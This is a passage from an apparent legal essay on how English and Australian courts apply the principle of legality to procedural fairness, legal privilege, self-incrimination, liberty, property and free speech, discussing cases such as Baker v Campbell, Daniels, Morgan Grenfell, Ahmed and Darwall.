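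Australian practice is also less distinctive than the phrase "protected right" suggests. Chen identified 33 cases in which the High Court discussed the principle of legality while French was chief justice. Ten did not name the principle, and four of those were about procedural fairness. The judges often protected fairness without describing it as part of a wider principle.

A better test is to ask how an English court would have decided *Saeed*. The closest comparison is *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), in which the Treasury had shut an Iranian bank out of the British financial market without warning. The statute allowed the bank to go to court afterwards but did not provide for a hearing beforehand. Lord Sumption relied on *Cooper* and said that a statute does not normally exclude the duty of fairness merely by laying down its own procedure. The bank won, and an English judge who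 followed that reasoning would probably have allowed Saeed to respond as well.

The government might have had a slightly stronger argument in England. In *Wiseman v Borneman* (1971), Lord Reid said that judges should add to a statutory procedure only if the procedure was not enough to achieve justice and the extra steps would not frustrate the Act's purpose. The Australian code was meant to deal with visa applications "efficiently and quickly", and contacting applicants abroad takes time. But a single letter would hardly have defeated that purpose, so the result would probably have been the same. The difference between English and Australian law could matter where extra steps would seriously disrupt a statutory scheme that does not clearly exclude them.

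The Australian approach does not guarantee a hearing either. In *Plaintiff S10/2011* (2012), people seeking to remain in Australia had asked the minister to use special powers to help them. The minister had no duty even to consider such requests. The High Court decided that the Act, read as a whole, did not require procedural fairness when he dealt with these requests.

In both countries, judges who recognise the right must still decide how much fairness a particular situation requires. Shamima Begum left Britain for Syria at fifteen, and the government later removed her citizenship. She appealed, but could not take part effectively from the camp where she was living. The Court of Appeal held that she had to be allowed back for a fair hearing. In 2021 the Supreme Court disagreed and said that the appeal should wait until she could take part without endangering the public, however long that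 took. The Legal Action Group, an English access-to-justice charity, argues that this decision destroyed the idea that national security cases have a minimum level of procedural protection.

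## Legal professional privilege and the privilege against self-incrimination

Both rights began as rules of evidence. Legal professional privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer that were made mainly for legal advice or litigation. The privilege against self-incrimination lets a person refuse to answer questions or produce material that could help convict them of a crime.

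When courts were the main places where anyone could demand documents or answers, judges rarely had to decide whether the privileges applied elsewhere. That changed as legislatures gave tax inspectors, regulators and the police their own powers to demand them, often with no trial in prospect. If the privileges were only rules about trials, these officials could ignore them, and there would be no right for the principle of legality to protect.

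English judges once treated legal professional privilege as only a rule of evidence. In the 1960s the Law Society, which then regulated solicitors in England and Wales, told a solicitor named Parry-Jones to produce accounts and other information about his clients' affairs. He objected that some of it was privileged. Lord Justice Diplock answered that privilege was irrelevant outside courts and similar tribunals because it was only a right to withhold evidence from them, as Lord Phillips recounted in the House of Lords' *In re McE* (2009).

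### Baker v Campbell and the search warrant

Australia's High Court took a similar view in *O'Reilly v State Bank of Victoria Commissioners*, but soon abandoned it. In *Baker v Campbell* (1983), the police wanted to seize documents from a law firm under section 10 of the Crimes Act 1914. That section let a justice of the peace authorise officers to enter any house, vessel or place, by force if necessary, and take anything that might be evidence of a federal offence. It did not mention lawyers, and on its ordinary meaning it let the police take a solicitor's letter like any other evidence.

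The court held, by four judges to three, that the police could not take privileged documents. The privilege exists so that clients will tell their lawyers everything, and a client who expects the police to read a letter will be as guarded as one who expects it to be read out in court. A privilege that applied only at trial would therefore fail to achieve its purpose.

The majority in *Baker* decided that the privilege was a right in itself, and that general words about seizing "anything" were not clear enough to remove it. The High Court of Australia's *The Daniels Corporation International Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2002) describes the presumption from *Potter v Minahan* as the foundation of that decision.

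### Daniels and the regulator's notice

*Daniels* concerned a demand for documents rather than a search. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) suspected a company, Daniels, of breaking the Trade Practices Act 1974. It served notices on the company's solicitors under section 155, which allowed it to demand any documents relating to a possible breach. Refusing to comply was an offence, for which an individual could go to prison for up to twelve months. The solicitors handed over some documents and withheld others as privileged.

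The Federal Court sided with the ACCC, relying partly on *Corporate Affairs Commission (NSW) v Yuill* (1991), in which the High Court held by three to two that inspectors could demand a company's privileged documents. Justice Brennan, in the majority, pointed out that when the legislation was passed in 1981, lawyers believed the privilege applied only in court. He thought judges should read the statute in light of that belief.

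In *Daniels* the High Court of Australia ruled for the company. The ACCC argued that because section 155 expressly protected the documents of State cabinets, Parliament must have meant to leave other confidential documents unprotected. The judges gave this argument little weight. The section also expressly removed the privilege against self-incrimination, and Parliament could have removed legal professional privilege in the same way if it had wanted to.

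The ACCC also had a power under section 155 to enter premises and inspect documents. The judges saw no real difference between that power and the search warrant in *Baker*, so the power could not extend to privileged documents. It would have been odd if the ACCC could obtain by post privileged documents that its officers could not inspect at the client's office.

The ACCC's best argument was that the privilege would obstruct its investigations. The judges answered that wrongdoers could not use a solicitor's office to hide their plans, because the privilege does not cover communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's help to break the law. Justice McHugh added that privileged documents must be a small proportion of those the ACCC could demand. The ACCC and its predecessor had accepted claims of privilege for years, which he took as evidence that they could work without the documents. The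 four judges who wrote jointly suggested that the court might now decide *Yuill* differently.

### Morgan Grenfell and the tax inspector

The House of Lords reached a similar result six months earlier in *R (Morgan Grenfell & Company Ltd) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2002). The bank had sold a tax avoidance scheme to Tesco. It had told the Inland Revenue how the scheme worked, and the two sides disagreed only about its tax consequences. The inspector nevertheless asked to see the bank's legal advice on whether the scheme would succeed.

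Section 20(1) of the Taxes Management Act 1970 let an inspector demand documents that might "contain information relevant to" a taxpayer's liability. Legal advice about a tax scheme fits that description well. All five judges in the two lower courts agreed with the Revenue that an inspector could demand such advice, but the House of Lords reversed them.

The Revenue had a better argument from the wording than the ACCC. The Act expressly protected privileged documents held by a lawyer but did not mention those held by the client, so it was natural to infer that Parliament had left the client's documents unprotected. On that reading, though, an inspector could demand the client's copy of a letter but not the solicitor's, and a client could avoid disclosure by leaving all the paperwork with the solicitor.

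The case digest *Regina v Special Commissioner And Another, ex parte Morgan Grenfell and Co* records that the House of Lords distinguished a necessary implication from a reasonable one, much as the High Court had in *Coco*. Parliament inserted the provisions expressly protecting lawyers in 1976, when *Parry-Jones* was still the leading authority. Anyone who believed that privilege did not apply outside court would have had good reason to include them, without meaning to deny privilege to clients.

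Lord Hoffmann called legal professional privilege "a fundamental human right long established in the common law". He considered it a necessary consequence of the right to skilled legal advice, which clients cannot get unless they can be frank. According to Dolton's *Tax Case Round-Up*, he also described the privilege as "absolute" and based it on access to justice as well as privacy.

"Absolute" means that judges do not weigh the privilege against the public interest in a particular case, although Parliament can still remove it. In *R v Derby Magistrates' Court, Ex parte B* (1996), a young man had confessed to killing a girl, then blamed his stepfather and was acquitted. When the stepfather later faced the same charge, his lawyers asked to see what the young man had told his own solicitors. The House of Lords refused, even though the notes might have helped an innocent man, because the judges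 thought future clients would be less honest with their lawyers if courts ever made exceptions.

Lord Hoffmann rejected the reasoning in *Parry-Jones* but thought the result was right, because the Law Society could use the documents only for its own investigation and had to keep them confidential. That explanation could have left a large gap in privilege, since many regulators can promise confidentiality, but later courts did not follow it far. The Law Gazette's *Professions* reports that in 2003 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from New Zealand, upheld a law firm's claim of privilege against a law society investigating a complaint. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal rejected a general exception for regulators.

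### McE and the bugged consultation

In February 2006 the solicitor Manmohan Sandhu appeared in court in Northern Ireland, charged with incitement to murder and acts intended to pervert the course of justice. The police had secretly recorded his conversations with clients at Antrim police station. After news of the case spread, other people in custody asked for assurances that nobody was listening to their legal consultations, which the police refused to give.

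The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allowed officials to authorise covert surveillance and made authorised surveillance "lawful for all purposes", but it did not mention legal professional privilege. General words like these had not been enough to override the privilege in *Daniels* and *Morgan Grenfell*. But in *McE*, all five judges in the House of Lords held that the Act allowed surveillance of privileged conversations.

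Lord Carswell thought it unlikely that this possibility had "passed unnoticed" in Parliament, according to the news report *Lawyer-client privilege can't stop surveillance, says House of Lords*. It was an obvious use of the Act, yet Parliament had not excluded it. The digest *McE, Re; McE v Prison Service of Northern Ireland and Another* adds that a code of practice under the Act contained detailed rules for monitoring privileged conversations, which the judges took as evidence that Parliament had such conversations in mind.

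Neither reason is entirely convincing. It was just as obvious in *Coco* that someone who installs a listening device may have to enter the building, and in *Morgan Grenfell* that a tax inspector might want to read tax advice. The code is also odd evidence, because the government issued it after Parliament had passed the Act.

Lord Phillips gave a better reason, which was that legal professional privilege had protected clients from having to disclose what they told their lawyers, but the common law had never given them a right not to be overheard. The Police Act 1997 already required a senior judicial figure to approve certain surveillance likely to reveal privileged matters, which makes sense only if such surveillance could be lawful. On his account, the 2000 Act removed less protection than the prisoners claimed.

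Documents and conversations also differ in practice. In *Daniels*, the High Court sent the case back so that a judge could decide which documents were privileged before the ACCC read them. Nobody can sort a conversation this way before it happens. The privilege does not cover a client and solicitor planning a crime, but the police usually cannot tell that they are planning one without listening.

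Separate statutes gave people in custody an express right to consult a solicitor "privately". Four of the five judges in *McE* held that a general Act about surveillance could override that right, but Lord Phillips disagreed on this point. The majority's holding is the most surprising part of the case, because the prisoners could rely on clear words from Parliament as well as the common law.

Officers still could not lawfully monitor legal consultations in prisons and police stations until the government tightened the procedure for authorising such surveillance. The lower court had held that the existing procedure did not comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government had not appealed on that point. Lord Phillips added that the surveillance would have to be rare, because if clients expect it they will not speak frankly and officers will learn nothing by listening.

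### Self-incrimination outside court

A suspect is often the best source of information about an offence, so the privilege against self-incrimination hinders investigators far more than legal professional privilege does. Australian courts have accepted that the privilege against self-incrimination applies outside court, but they have been more willing to find that a statute excludes it.

In *Sorby v Commonwealth* (1983), the High Court held that the privilege also allowed a witness to refuse to answer incriminating questions from a royal commission, an official inquiry that can summon people but cannot convict them. It found that the general duty to answer in the federal Royal Commissions Act did not remove the privilege. A witness's answers could still do serious damage, because the police might use them to build a case.

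*Pyneboard v Trade Practices Commission*, decided in the same year, involved a notice under section 155, the provision later at issue in *Daniels*. The section expressly barred people from refusing to answer because the answer might incriminate them. It did not mention the related privilege in dispute, which allows people to refuse to expose themselves to a civil penalty, such as a fine that a court imposes without a criminal conviction.

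The High Court held that people who received a notice could not rely on the privilege. Three of the judges thought it "irrational" to suppose that Parliament would make someone admit a crime but excuse them from admitting a lesser breach. They also reasoned that often only the participants in an anti-competitive deal know about it, so if they could stay silent, the regulator would find it virtually impossible to prove that the deal existed.

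This second argument explains much of the difference between the two privileges. A right to silence can end an investigation, because a company's director may be the only person who can describe a secret price-fixing meeting. Legal professional privilege rarely prevents an investigation from succeeding. The company's lawyer usually learns about the meeting from the director, and a regulator who cannot read the lawyer's advice can still question the director and demand the company's ordinary records.

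It remains unclear how badly a right must obstruct a statute before judges will infer that Parliament removed it. Under *Coco*, an implication could displace the presumption if it was needed to stop a provision from becoming "inoperative or meaningless". McHugh's test in *Daniels* was a little looser, also allowing an implication if the right would largely frustrate the statute's object. Two of the majority judges in *Yuill* had earlier gone much further, relying on the risk that privilege would hamper inspectors or significantly diminish their ability to do their work. Almost any right could fail that test, because protecting people under investigation makes investigating them harder. Meagher (2023), in *Fundamental Rights and Necessary Implication*, argues that the High Court has since moved away from *Coco*'s strict test and now gives more weight to a statute's context.

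The related privilege against exposure to penalties shows that a rule of evidence is not automatically a fundamental right. In *Daniels*, four judges, writing jointly, saw little if any reason to recognise it outside court proceedings. They noted that the court had never treated it as a right in itself, and suggested that this might be a firmer basis for *Pyneboard* than the wording of section 155.

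### Limits on using compelled answers

When Parliament forces people to incriminate themselves, it often restricts what prosecutors can do with the answers. Under section 155 as it stood in *Daniels*, an individual's answer was not admissible against them in criminal proceedings, except for offences under that section, such as knowingly giving false information. A regulator could still use the answer to seek a civil penalty.

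The Australian Crime Commission Act 2002 has a broader version, which Davis describes in *The Right to Silence* as fairly typical. Witnesses must answer the examiner's questions, but if they first claim that an answer might incriminate them, prosecutors cannot use that answer against them in a criminal trial or a claim for a penalty. Prosecutors can still use it to prove that the witness lied, and in proceedings to confiscate assets. A witness who answers without making the claim loses the protection, even if they did not know about the rule.

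These restrictions do not fully replace the privilege. If a suspect has to tell an examiner where she hid a set of accounts, the prosecutor cannot read her answer to the jury. But if the statute bars only the answer itself, investigators may be able to find the accounts and use those instead. Several judges in *Sorby* stressed that the privilege protects people against this "derivative use", which is one reason a ban on using the answers did not show that Parliament had removed the privilege.

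The restrictions can also make it easier for a court to accept that a statute has removed the privilege, because the person keeps some protection. In *X7* and the *Lee* cases, the High Court later divided over whether similar powers allow investigators to question someone already charged.

Under the 2002 Act, an examiner can make a suspect describe a crime. A lawyer, however, may refuse to reveal privileged communications, including what the suspect told the lawyer about the crime, unless the client agrees. The examiner can still demand the client's name and address.

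### Who holds each right

Legal professional privilege belongs to the client, even though the lawyer usually receives the demand for documents. The client can waive it, and the lawyer cannot maintain it for their own benefit. Lord Phillips noted in *McE* that when Sandhu, a lawyer, asked a court to stop his prosecution because the police had recorded his consultations, nobody pointed out that the right to privacy belonged to his clients.

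Companies can claim legal professional privilege. Daniels, a company, and Morgan Grenfell, a bank, both did so successfully. In *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex Refining* (1993), however, the High Court held that a company cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. The authority was prosecuting the oil company Caltex for polluting the sea and wanted the company's records. Caltex argued that it should not have to supply evidence against itself.

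The judges rejected that argument by four to three. The majority linked the privilege to the abuses of old English courts that forced suspects to answer questions under oath, and thought its modern purpose was to protect human dignity and personal freedom. A company has no human dignity to protect and cannot be tortured into a false confession. The majority also thought that companies were often powerful enough to look after themselves, and that corporate crimes could be very hard to prove without company records.

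The dissenting judges justified the privilege differently, as part of a system in which the prosecution must prove its case without help from the accused. If that is its purpose, it should apply to any defendant, whether a person or a company.

The judges disagreed about who could claim the privilege against self-incrimination because they disagreed about why it exists. Legal professional privilege does not raise this problem, because the reason for it applies to a company much as it does to a person. Companies have to comply with complicated laws, and a lawyer who does not know all the facts will advise them badly. The High Court could therefore uphold Daniels's claim to legal professional privilege in the same judgment in which its joint majority said that *Caltex* also prevents companies from relying on the privilege against exposure to penalties.

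Two countries can recognise the same right but extend it to different people. English courts have let companies claim the privilege against self-incrimination since *Triplex Safety Glass v Lancegaye* (1939). Unless a statute required otherwise, an English company might therefore withhold a document that an Australian company in the same position would have to produce.

However, a right's stated purpose does not always settle its limits. In *R (Prudential plc) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2013), an inspector used the same power as in *Morgan Grenfell* to demand documents about tax advice a company had taken from the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers. Clients need to be as frank with an accountant who advises on tax law as with a solicitor who does so. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless refused to extend legal professional privilege to accountants. The majority worried about where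 the extension would stop and left the decision to Parliament. Lord Sumption, dissenting, thought the privilege should depend on the kind of advice a client sought, not the adviser's profession.

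## Personal liberty and property

Judges did not treat the two privileges as rights outside the courtroom until the late twentieth century, but they have protected personal liberty and property for far longer. In Magna Carta in 1215, the king promised not to imprison free men or strip them of their possessions except by the lawful judgment of their equals or the law of the land.

Parliament interferes with property much more often than with personal liberty. Few statutes let officials detain someone whom no court has convicted, and legislators usually know when they are voting for one. But every tax takes people's money, and every planning, tenancy or food safety law limits what owners can do with their land or goods. Courts can demand unmistakable words for each new power of detention without obstructing ordinary government, but it is less clear that they can do so for each interference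 with property.

### Detention for questioning

In *Williams v The Queen* (1986), police in Tasmania arrested a man on suspicion of burglary and questioned him about other break-ins before taking him to court. State law required them to bring an arrested person before a justice as soon as practicable. The prosecution argued that the law left time for reasonable inquiries, but the High Court of Australia disagreed.

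The judges took "practicable" to refer to the time needed to reach a justice who could deal with the case. Police could ask questions while they waited, but could not delay the hearing to ask more. Justices Mason and Brennan started from the common law, under which police arrest people to bring them to court and have no power to hold them just for questioning. Parliament had not created that power merely by setting a flexible deadline.

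Mason and Brennan accepted that their reading could make crimes harder to solve. They thought that legislators, not judges, should decide how much liberty to give up for better policing. The federal Parliament did so in a 1991 Act that let police hold most suspects for up to four hours of questioning, with extensions if a judicial officer agreed, and Tasmania passed its own law in 1995. The majority in *Coco* expected legislators to give rights this kind of attention.

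Chen counts *Re Bolton; Ex parte Beane* (1987) among the significant cases from the years when Australian judges revived the principle. Beane had deserted from the United States Marines and was living in Australia. An Act about visiting military forces let Australian police arrest certain deserters, but Beane had not come to Australia with a visiting force. The minister who introduced the bill had told Parliament that it would cover deserters like him. The High Court still ordered his release, because the Act did not clearly authorise his arrest and the judges would not accept the minister's speech as a substitute for clear words in the Act.

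### Khawaja and immigration detention

British immigration law let officers detain and remove an "illegal entrant". In 1980 the House of Lords held in *Zamir* that an officer needed only reasonable grounds to believe that someone had entered illegally, so a judge who thought the officer reasonable but mistaken could not order the person's release. The House of Lords abandoned that view in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Khawaja* (1984).

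The power applied to an illegal entrant, not to anyone an officer reasonably believed to be one. The government therefore needed the judges to read extra words into the Act, and Lord Scarman refused to do so where a person's liberty was at stake. He said that Parliament had to make its meaning crystal clear if it wanted to stop judges from checking the facts. Judges would decide for themselves whether the person had entered illegally, and the government would have to prove that they had.

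Khawaja still lost, because the evidence showed that he had deceived an immigration officer about his plans. The House of Lords heard his appeal together with that of Khera, who had come to join his father. Khera won because the government could not prove that he had lied about being married. Under *Zamir*, an officer's reasonable suspicion might have been enough to remove him.

Lord Scarman added that the law protects everyone within the jurisdiction, whether British or not. This makes personal liberty wider than the right Justice O'Connor recognised in 1908, which depended on Minahan being a member of the Australian community.

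Judges have not always required clear statutory words to authorise detention. During the First World War, Parliament let the government make regulations for public safety and the defence of the realm. The government made a regulation allowing internment without trial and used it to intern Arthur Zadig, a naturalised British subject born in Germany. The Act did not mention internment, but the House of Lords upheld the regulation in *R v Halliday* (1917), with only Lord Shaw dissenting.

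Clear statutory words can override even this right. In *Al-Kateb v Godwin* (2004), the High Court of Australia held by four to three that the Migration Act required officials to keep a stateless man in detention although they had no real prospect of removing him in the foreseeable future.

### Whether liberty includes freedom of movement

In all these cases, liberty meant freedom from physical confinement, which the tort of false imprisonment protects. Freedom of movement is mostly a residual liberty, so other people can often lawfully obstruct it.

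In the classic case of *Bird v Jones* (1845), part of Hammersmith Bridge in London had been enclosed for paying spectators at a regatta. Bird climbed into the enclosure and tried to walk through it. The police stopped him but left him free to go back. The court held that this was not imprisonment, because he could still leave by another route. The Solicitors Journal's *R v McCafferty* reports that the point came up again in 2026, when prosecutors in a public nuisance case argued that everyone has a right to leave private premises. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument.

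In *R (Jalloh) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a curfew was imprisonment at common law, even though the man subject to it could physically have left his home. The Home Office had fitted him with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay at home from 11 pm to 7 am, and he risked prosecution if he left. The Court of Appeal had already decided in another case that the government's power to control where people in his position lived did not include a power to impose curfews.

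The principle of legality can also apply to freedom of movement when no one is confined, as it did to Minahan's right to return home. But it protects everyday movement less, because many statutes exist to restrict movement. The trial judge in *Kassam v Hazzard* (2021) thought that limiting people's movements was exactly the kind of thing public health legislation allowed a minister to do. Traffic laws and quarantine powers would have almost no use if they could not restrict movement, whereas most statutes work without a power to detain people.

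### Taking land and goods

A man named Clissold fenced off land in New South Wales that he did not own, and treated it as his for about ten years. The government then took it for a public school. Clissold had not been there long enough to defeat a claim by the true owner, but none had come forward. The government refused to compensate his estate because he had no title to the land.

In *Clissold v Perry* (1904), the High Court of Australia ruled for Clissold's estate because his possession gave him an interest that was good against everyone except the true owner, which the government was not. Chief Justice Griffith said that courts should not read this kind of statute as interfering with vested interests unless Parliament clearly intended it. The Privy Council agreed in 1907. The presumption could therefore protect even a squatter, and courts now apply similar reasoning to native title.

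Layard (2025), in *Darwall and the Public Life of Private Property*, quotes Lord Warrington's 1927 version of the rule, from another Australian appeal to the Privy Council. A statute does not take private property without compensation unless Parliament expresses that intention "in clear and unambiguous terms". In a 2022 planning case, the UK Supreme Court described a 1961 use of this rule as an early example of the principle of legality.

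The rule applies to goods as well as land. Varuhas cites *Newcastle Breweries v The King* (1920), in which the Admiralty had requisitioned a company's rum during the First World War under a regulation that denied owners the market price. The judge held the regulation invalid because Parliament had not clearly authorised the government to take goods for less than they were worth.

Owners can rely on the presumption even when the government offers compensation. In *R & R Fazzolari Pty Ltd v Parramatta City Council* (2009), a council near Sydney planned to acquire private land compulsorily and transfer it to a developer as part of a large redevelopment. The owners would have been compensated but did not want to sell. State law generally barred councils from acquiring land for resale without the owner's approval. The council argued that it wanted the land to redevelop the town centre, and that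 the transfer was only a means of doing so.

The High Court ruled for the owners. Chief Justice French said that when a statute has more than one possible meaning, courts should choose the one that interferes least with private property rights. His version of the rule is broader than Lord Warrington's because it protects an owner's choice to keep the land as well as the land's value.

The presumption matters more for Australian state laws than for federal ones. The Constitution requires federal laws for acquiring property to provide "just terms", but it does not require this of state laws. An owner whose land is taken under a state law has to rely on the state's compensation statute and on how courts interpret it.

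### Frozen assets in Ahmed

In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the government had frozen the assets of five men whom the Treasury or a United Nations committee linked to terrorism. It had not detained the men or taken ownership of their property. Hope (2010), in *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others (FC)*, described how the freezes affected them.

The men could not receive or use any money or property without a Treasury licence. Anyone who gave them money, however little, committed a crime. The freezes had no time limit. Hani Youssef, an Egyptian living in London, had no access to money after September 2005 and depended on what his wife bought with welfare benefits. Until shortly before the hearing, she had to report everything the household spent, including the children's purchases. Three of the other men were brothers whom the police had never arrested for a terrorist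 offence. Their marriages broke down, and two of them disappeared.

The Treasury relied on the United Nations Act 1946, which let the government make any provision that appeared "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain UN Security Council decisions. Ministers had to lay each order before Parliament, but Parliament did not vote on it. Hope found that in the 1946 debates members had talked about economic sanctions against aggressive states, and nobody had suggested that the government would use the power against people in Britain.

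One of the orders, the Terrorism Order, allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The Security Council had called for freezes on people who commit or assist terrorist acts, but had not mentioned suspicion. Hope accepted that a suspicion test might well be expedient, since it made targets easier to identify, but he would not let a word as general as "expedient" authorise such a serious interference with basic rights. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the order.

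The Al-Qaida Order applied automatically to everyone on a list kept by a Security Council committee. The government had a stronger argument for this order, because it had done exactly what the Security Council required. But the people on the list had no effective way to challenge the committee's decision. A British judge could confirm that a name was on the list but could not decide whether it belonged there. Even the British government could not remove a name on its own. It had asked the committee to remove Youssef, and by the time of the hearing the committee had not agreed.

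Six of the seven judges held that the 1946 Act did not authorise this part of the order either. Lord Brown dissented. He thought Parliament would have faced no political backlash over freezes that Britain had to impose under international law, so there was little point in requiring another Act. Lord Rodger accepted that the backlash might be small, but replied that elected members, not ministers, should still decide whether to bring in a system with such serious problems.

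*Ahmed* strongly supports protecting people's basic rights, but its support for property alone is less certain. The Al-Qaida Order interfered with both property and access to the courts, and Lord Hope relied on the two together. By the time of the hearing, people could challenge a Terrorism Order freeze in court, but he still thought that order invalid. He described the right at stake as that of individuals to live their lives as they choose, and agreed with an earlier judge that the men were effectively "prisoners of the state", a description that a modest restriction on someone's bank account would not have justified.

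About two weeks after the judgment, Parliament passed an emergency Act restoring the freezes. A permanent Act followed in December 2010, which kept the government's power to freeze assets but required reasonable belief, rather than suspicion, for a long-term freeze. Later claimants, including Ismailov, faced sanctions legislation that Parliament had written in much more detail.

### The objection from ordinary regulation

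In his dissent, Lord Brown pointed out that almost any order under the 1946 Act would interfere with someone's fundamental rights. A ban on trade with another country, for example, stops exporters from carrying out contracts they have already signed. If general words could never authorise such interference, the government could not use the Act for the sanctions Parliament had in mind.

The same objection applies to most regulation. A safety rule can make goods in a warehouse unsellable, and a conservation rule can stop an owner from building on a field. If courts required unmistakable words in the statute each time, officials with ordinary regulation-making powers could do very little. Owners would also gain an advantage over tenants, workers and neighbours, whose interests the law might not treat as fundamental. Layard cites the South African scholar André van der Walt, who warned against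 assuming that property should take priority over other rights or wider social concerns.

A tax Act normally states who must pay and how much, so the presumption causes difficulty only when an official tries to raise money under a vaguer power. After the First World War, the Food Controller charged a dairy company two pence a gallon for permission to buy milk in certain counties. In *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies* (1922), the House of Lords held that his general powers over the food supply did not allow this. Parliament remained free to tax milk itself.

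For other laws, courts could limit the presumption to vested rights, as Griffith's words in *Clissold* suggest. They would then more readily apply a new licensing rule to someone who hoped to open a pub than to someone who already held a licence. But the presumption would still cover much regulation of land, because a new planning law can take away existing owners' right to build.

Limiting the presumption to expropriation would work better for planning. Layard quotes a 1960 case from Northern Ireland about restrictions on development, in which Viscount Simonds said that such limits could apply "without a cry being raised that Magna Carta is dethroned". The owner loses some uses of the land but keeps the land. But the men in *Ahmed* still owned their frozen money, so a presumption limited to expropriation would not have protected it.

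Lord Hope answered by asking how severe the interference was. He accepted that Parliament must have expected some interference with property under the 1946 Act, but an interference could be "so great, so overwhelming and so timeless" that, without an effective way to challenge it, it needed Parliament's express authority. Lord Rodger drew a similar line between a ban on trade, which Parliament must have foreseen, and a freeze on nearly everything a person owned. This approach deals best with the objection but is the least predictable. A minister drafting new regulations can usually tell whether they take someone's land, but cannot be sure when a judge will find a restriction overwhelming.

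Courts can also ask whether the government needed to interfere with property at all. In *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd* (2024), a UK Supreme Court case, a water company had about 100 outfalls into a privately owned canal. Some of these outfalls released untreated sewage when the company's sewers were overloaded. The company argued that the statute regulating sewerage prevented the canal's owner from suing unless there was negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

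The judges relied on the principle of legality and on a related presumption that Parliament does not intend public bodies to interfere with private rights unless the interference is inevitable. The pollution was not inevitable, because the company could have prevented it by investing in better infrastructure. The statute also stated that it did not permit the discharge of foul water into watercourses. The canal's owner could therefore sue, even though nobody had taken the canal.

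The Supreme Court accepted that an order to build expensive new sewers might conflict with the regulator's control over investment and customers' bills, so a judge could instead award damages until the company was able to invest in a solution. Protecting property this way makes pollution more expensive but leaves the government's regulatory scheme in place.

The rule about inevitable interference is much older than the modern principle of legality. In *Metropolitan Asylum District v Hill* (1881), the House of Lords held that a general power to build hospitals did not allow a public body to put a smallpox hospital where it would be a nuisance to the neighbours. But in *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining* (1981), the neighbours could not sue over nuisance that any oil refinery on the site would inevitably cause, because Parliament had authorised a refinery there.

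### Camping on Dartmoor

Alexander and Diana Darwall own an estate on Dartmoor, a national park in south-west England. The estate includes part of the Dartmoor Commons, privately owned moorland where other local people may graze animals. The Dartmoor Commons Act 1985 gives the public a right of access "on foot and on horseback for the purpose of open-air recreation". The Darwalls worried about harm from people camping near their land and asked the court to declare that the Act gave no right to camp.

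The High Court ruled for the Darwalls, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The UK Supreme Court's summary of the issues in the final appeal, *Dartmoor National Park Authority (Respondent) v Darwall and another (Appellants)*, lists both the principle of legality and a principle against expropriation among the Darwalls' arguments. All five Supreme Court judges ruled against them.

Sales and Stephens (2025), in *Darwall and another (Appellants) v Dartmoor National Park Authority (Respondent)*, started with the ordinary meaning of the words. Camping is a form of open-air recreation. "On foot and on horseback" describes how people must reach the commons, not everything they may do there. If the phrase did limit their activities, a walker would have no right to stop for a picnic, which the judges thought absurd. The Act also applied an earlier statute's list of prohibited activities,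 which included lighting fires but not camping.

The Darwalls argued that only clear words could remove their right to sue campers for trespass. Sales and Stephens interpreted the Act before considering this argument. They found no ambiguity, so they concluded that the principle of legality did not help the Darwalls.

This explanation is too brief to be fully convincing. In *Simms*, Lord Hoffmann said that courts presume "even the most general words" to be subject to basic rights, so the Darwalls may not have needed to show that "open-air recreation", a general phrase, was ambiguous. Layard observes that the judges did not separately consider the effect of general words. The High Court judge had also found that the phrase did not include camping, which suggests that its meaning was open to some doubt.

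The result is easier to defend. The Act expressly provides that a person who enters the commons properly for open-air recreation "shall not be treated as a trespasser". Parliament had therefore considered the owners' right to sue and decided to restrict it. In *Coco*, by contrast, the statute did not mention entry. Once Parliament had clearly removed the right to sue people enjoying the open air, it hardly needed to list picnicking, kite-flying and camping separately.

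Sales and Stephens also noted that the landowners benefit in return, because the park authority can make and enforce byelaws, appoint wardens and close parts of the commons for a time. They thought this would probably protect the land better than owners confronting campers and suing them one by one. An earlier judge, discussing a law that let tenants buy out their landlords, had warned that courts should read such a law fairly, to give tenants the benefits Parliament intended, and not so narrowly that it protects owners at the tenants' expense. Sales and Stephens endorsed that warning.

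*Darwall* does not establish that property rights fall outside the principle of legality, or that only expropriation engages it. The judges referred to a "right to protect private property", whereas the judges in the canal case had called the peaceful enjoyment of property a fundamental right. Layard doubts that this difference matters much, because the principle applied in both cases. The order of the reasoning may matter more, because if later judges follow it, owners will have to find an ambiguity in the statute before they can rely on the principle, which Coco did not have to do.

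## Freedom of expression

At common law, freedom of speech is mostly a residual liberty. People may say whatever the laws on defamation, contempt of court, official secrets and so on do not forbid. People who are locked up unlawfully can sue for false imprisonment, and owners can sue trespassers, but there is no general tort of silencing someone. A newspaper may refuse to print a letter, and hecklers may drown out a speaker in a park, usually without giving anyone a claim against them.

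This makes it hard to explain why the principle of legality should protect speech. A rule against making speeches on a station platform takes away some residual liberty, but so does every other prohibition, such as a rule against smoking there. If courts require clear statutory authority for the first rule but not the second, they need a reason to treat speech differently.

History is part of the reason. In the eighteenth century Blackstone called this freedom essential to a free state, and in 1891 Lord Coleridge said it was in the public interest for individuals to have and use a right of free speech. But Coleridge added "so long as no wrongful act is done". Since the law decides which acts are wrongful, the right he described might still be only a residual liberty.

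Better evidence that freedom of expression is a fundamental right comes from cases in which judges shaped other rules to protect it. In *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers* (1993), the House of Lords held that a local authority could not sue for defamation, because such claims would discourage people from speaking freely. The decision treated free speech as a reason to limit defamation law, which implies that free speech is more than whatever that law leaves unrestricted.

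Political importance alone has not always been enough to make a right fundamental. Singh counts freedom of expression among the rights that the common law treats as fundamental, but notes that the common law has not always treated freedom of assembly the same way, although demonstrations are one of the main ways people express opinions.

### Simms and the prison interviews

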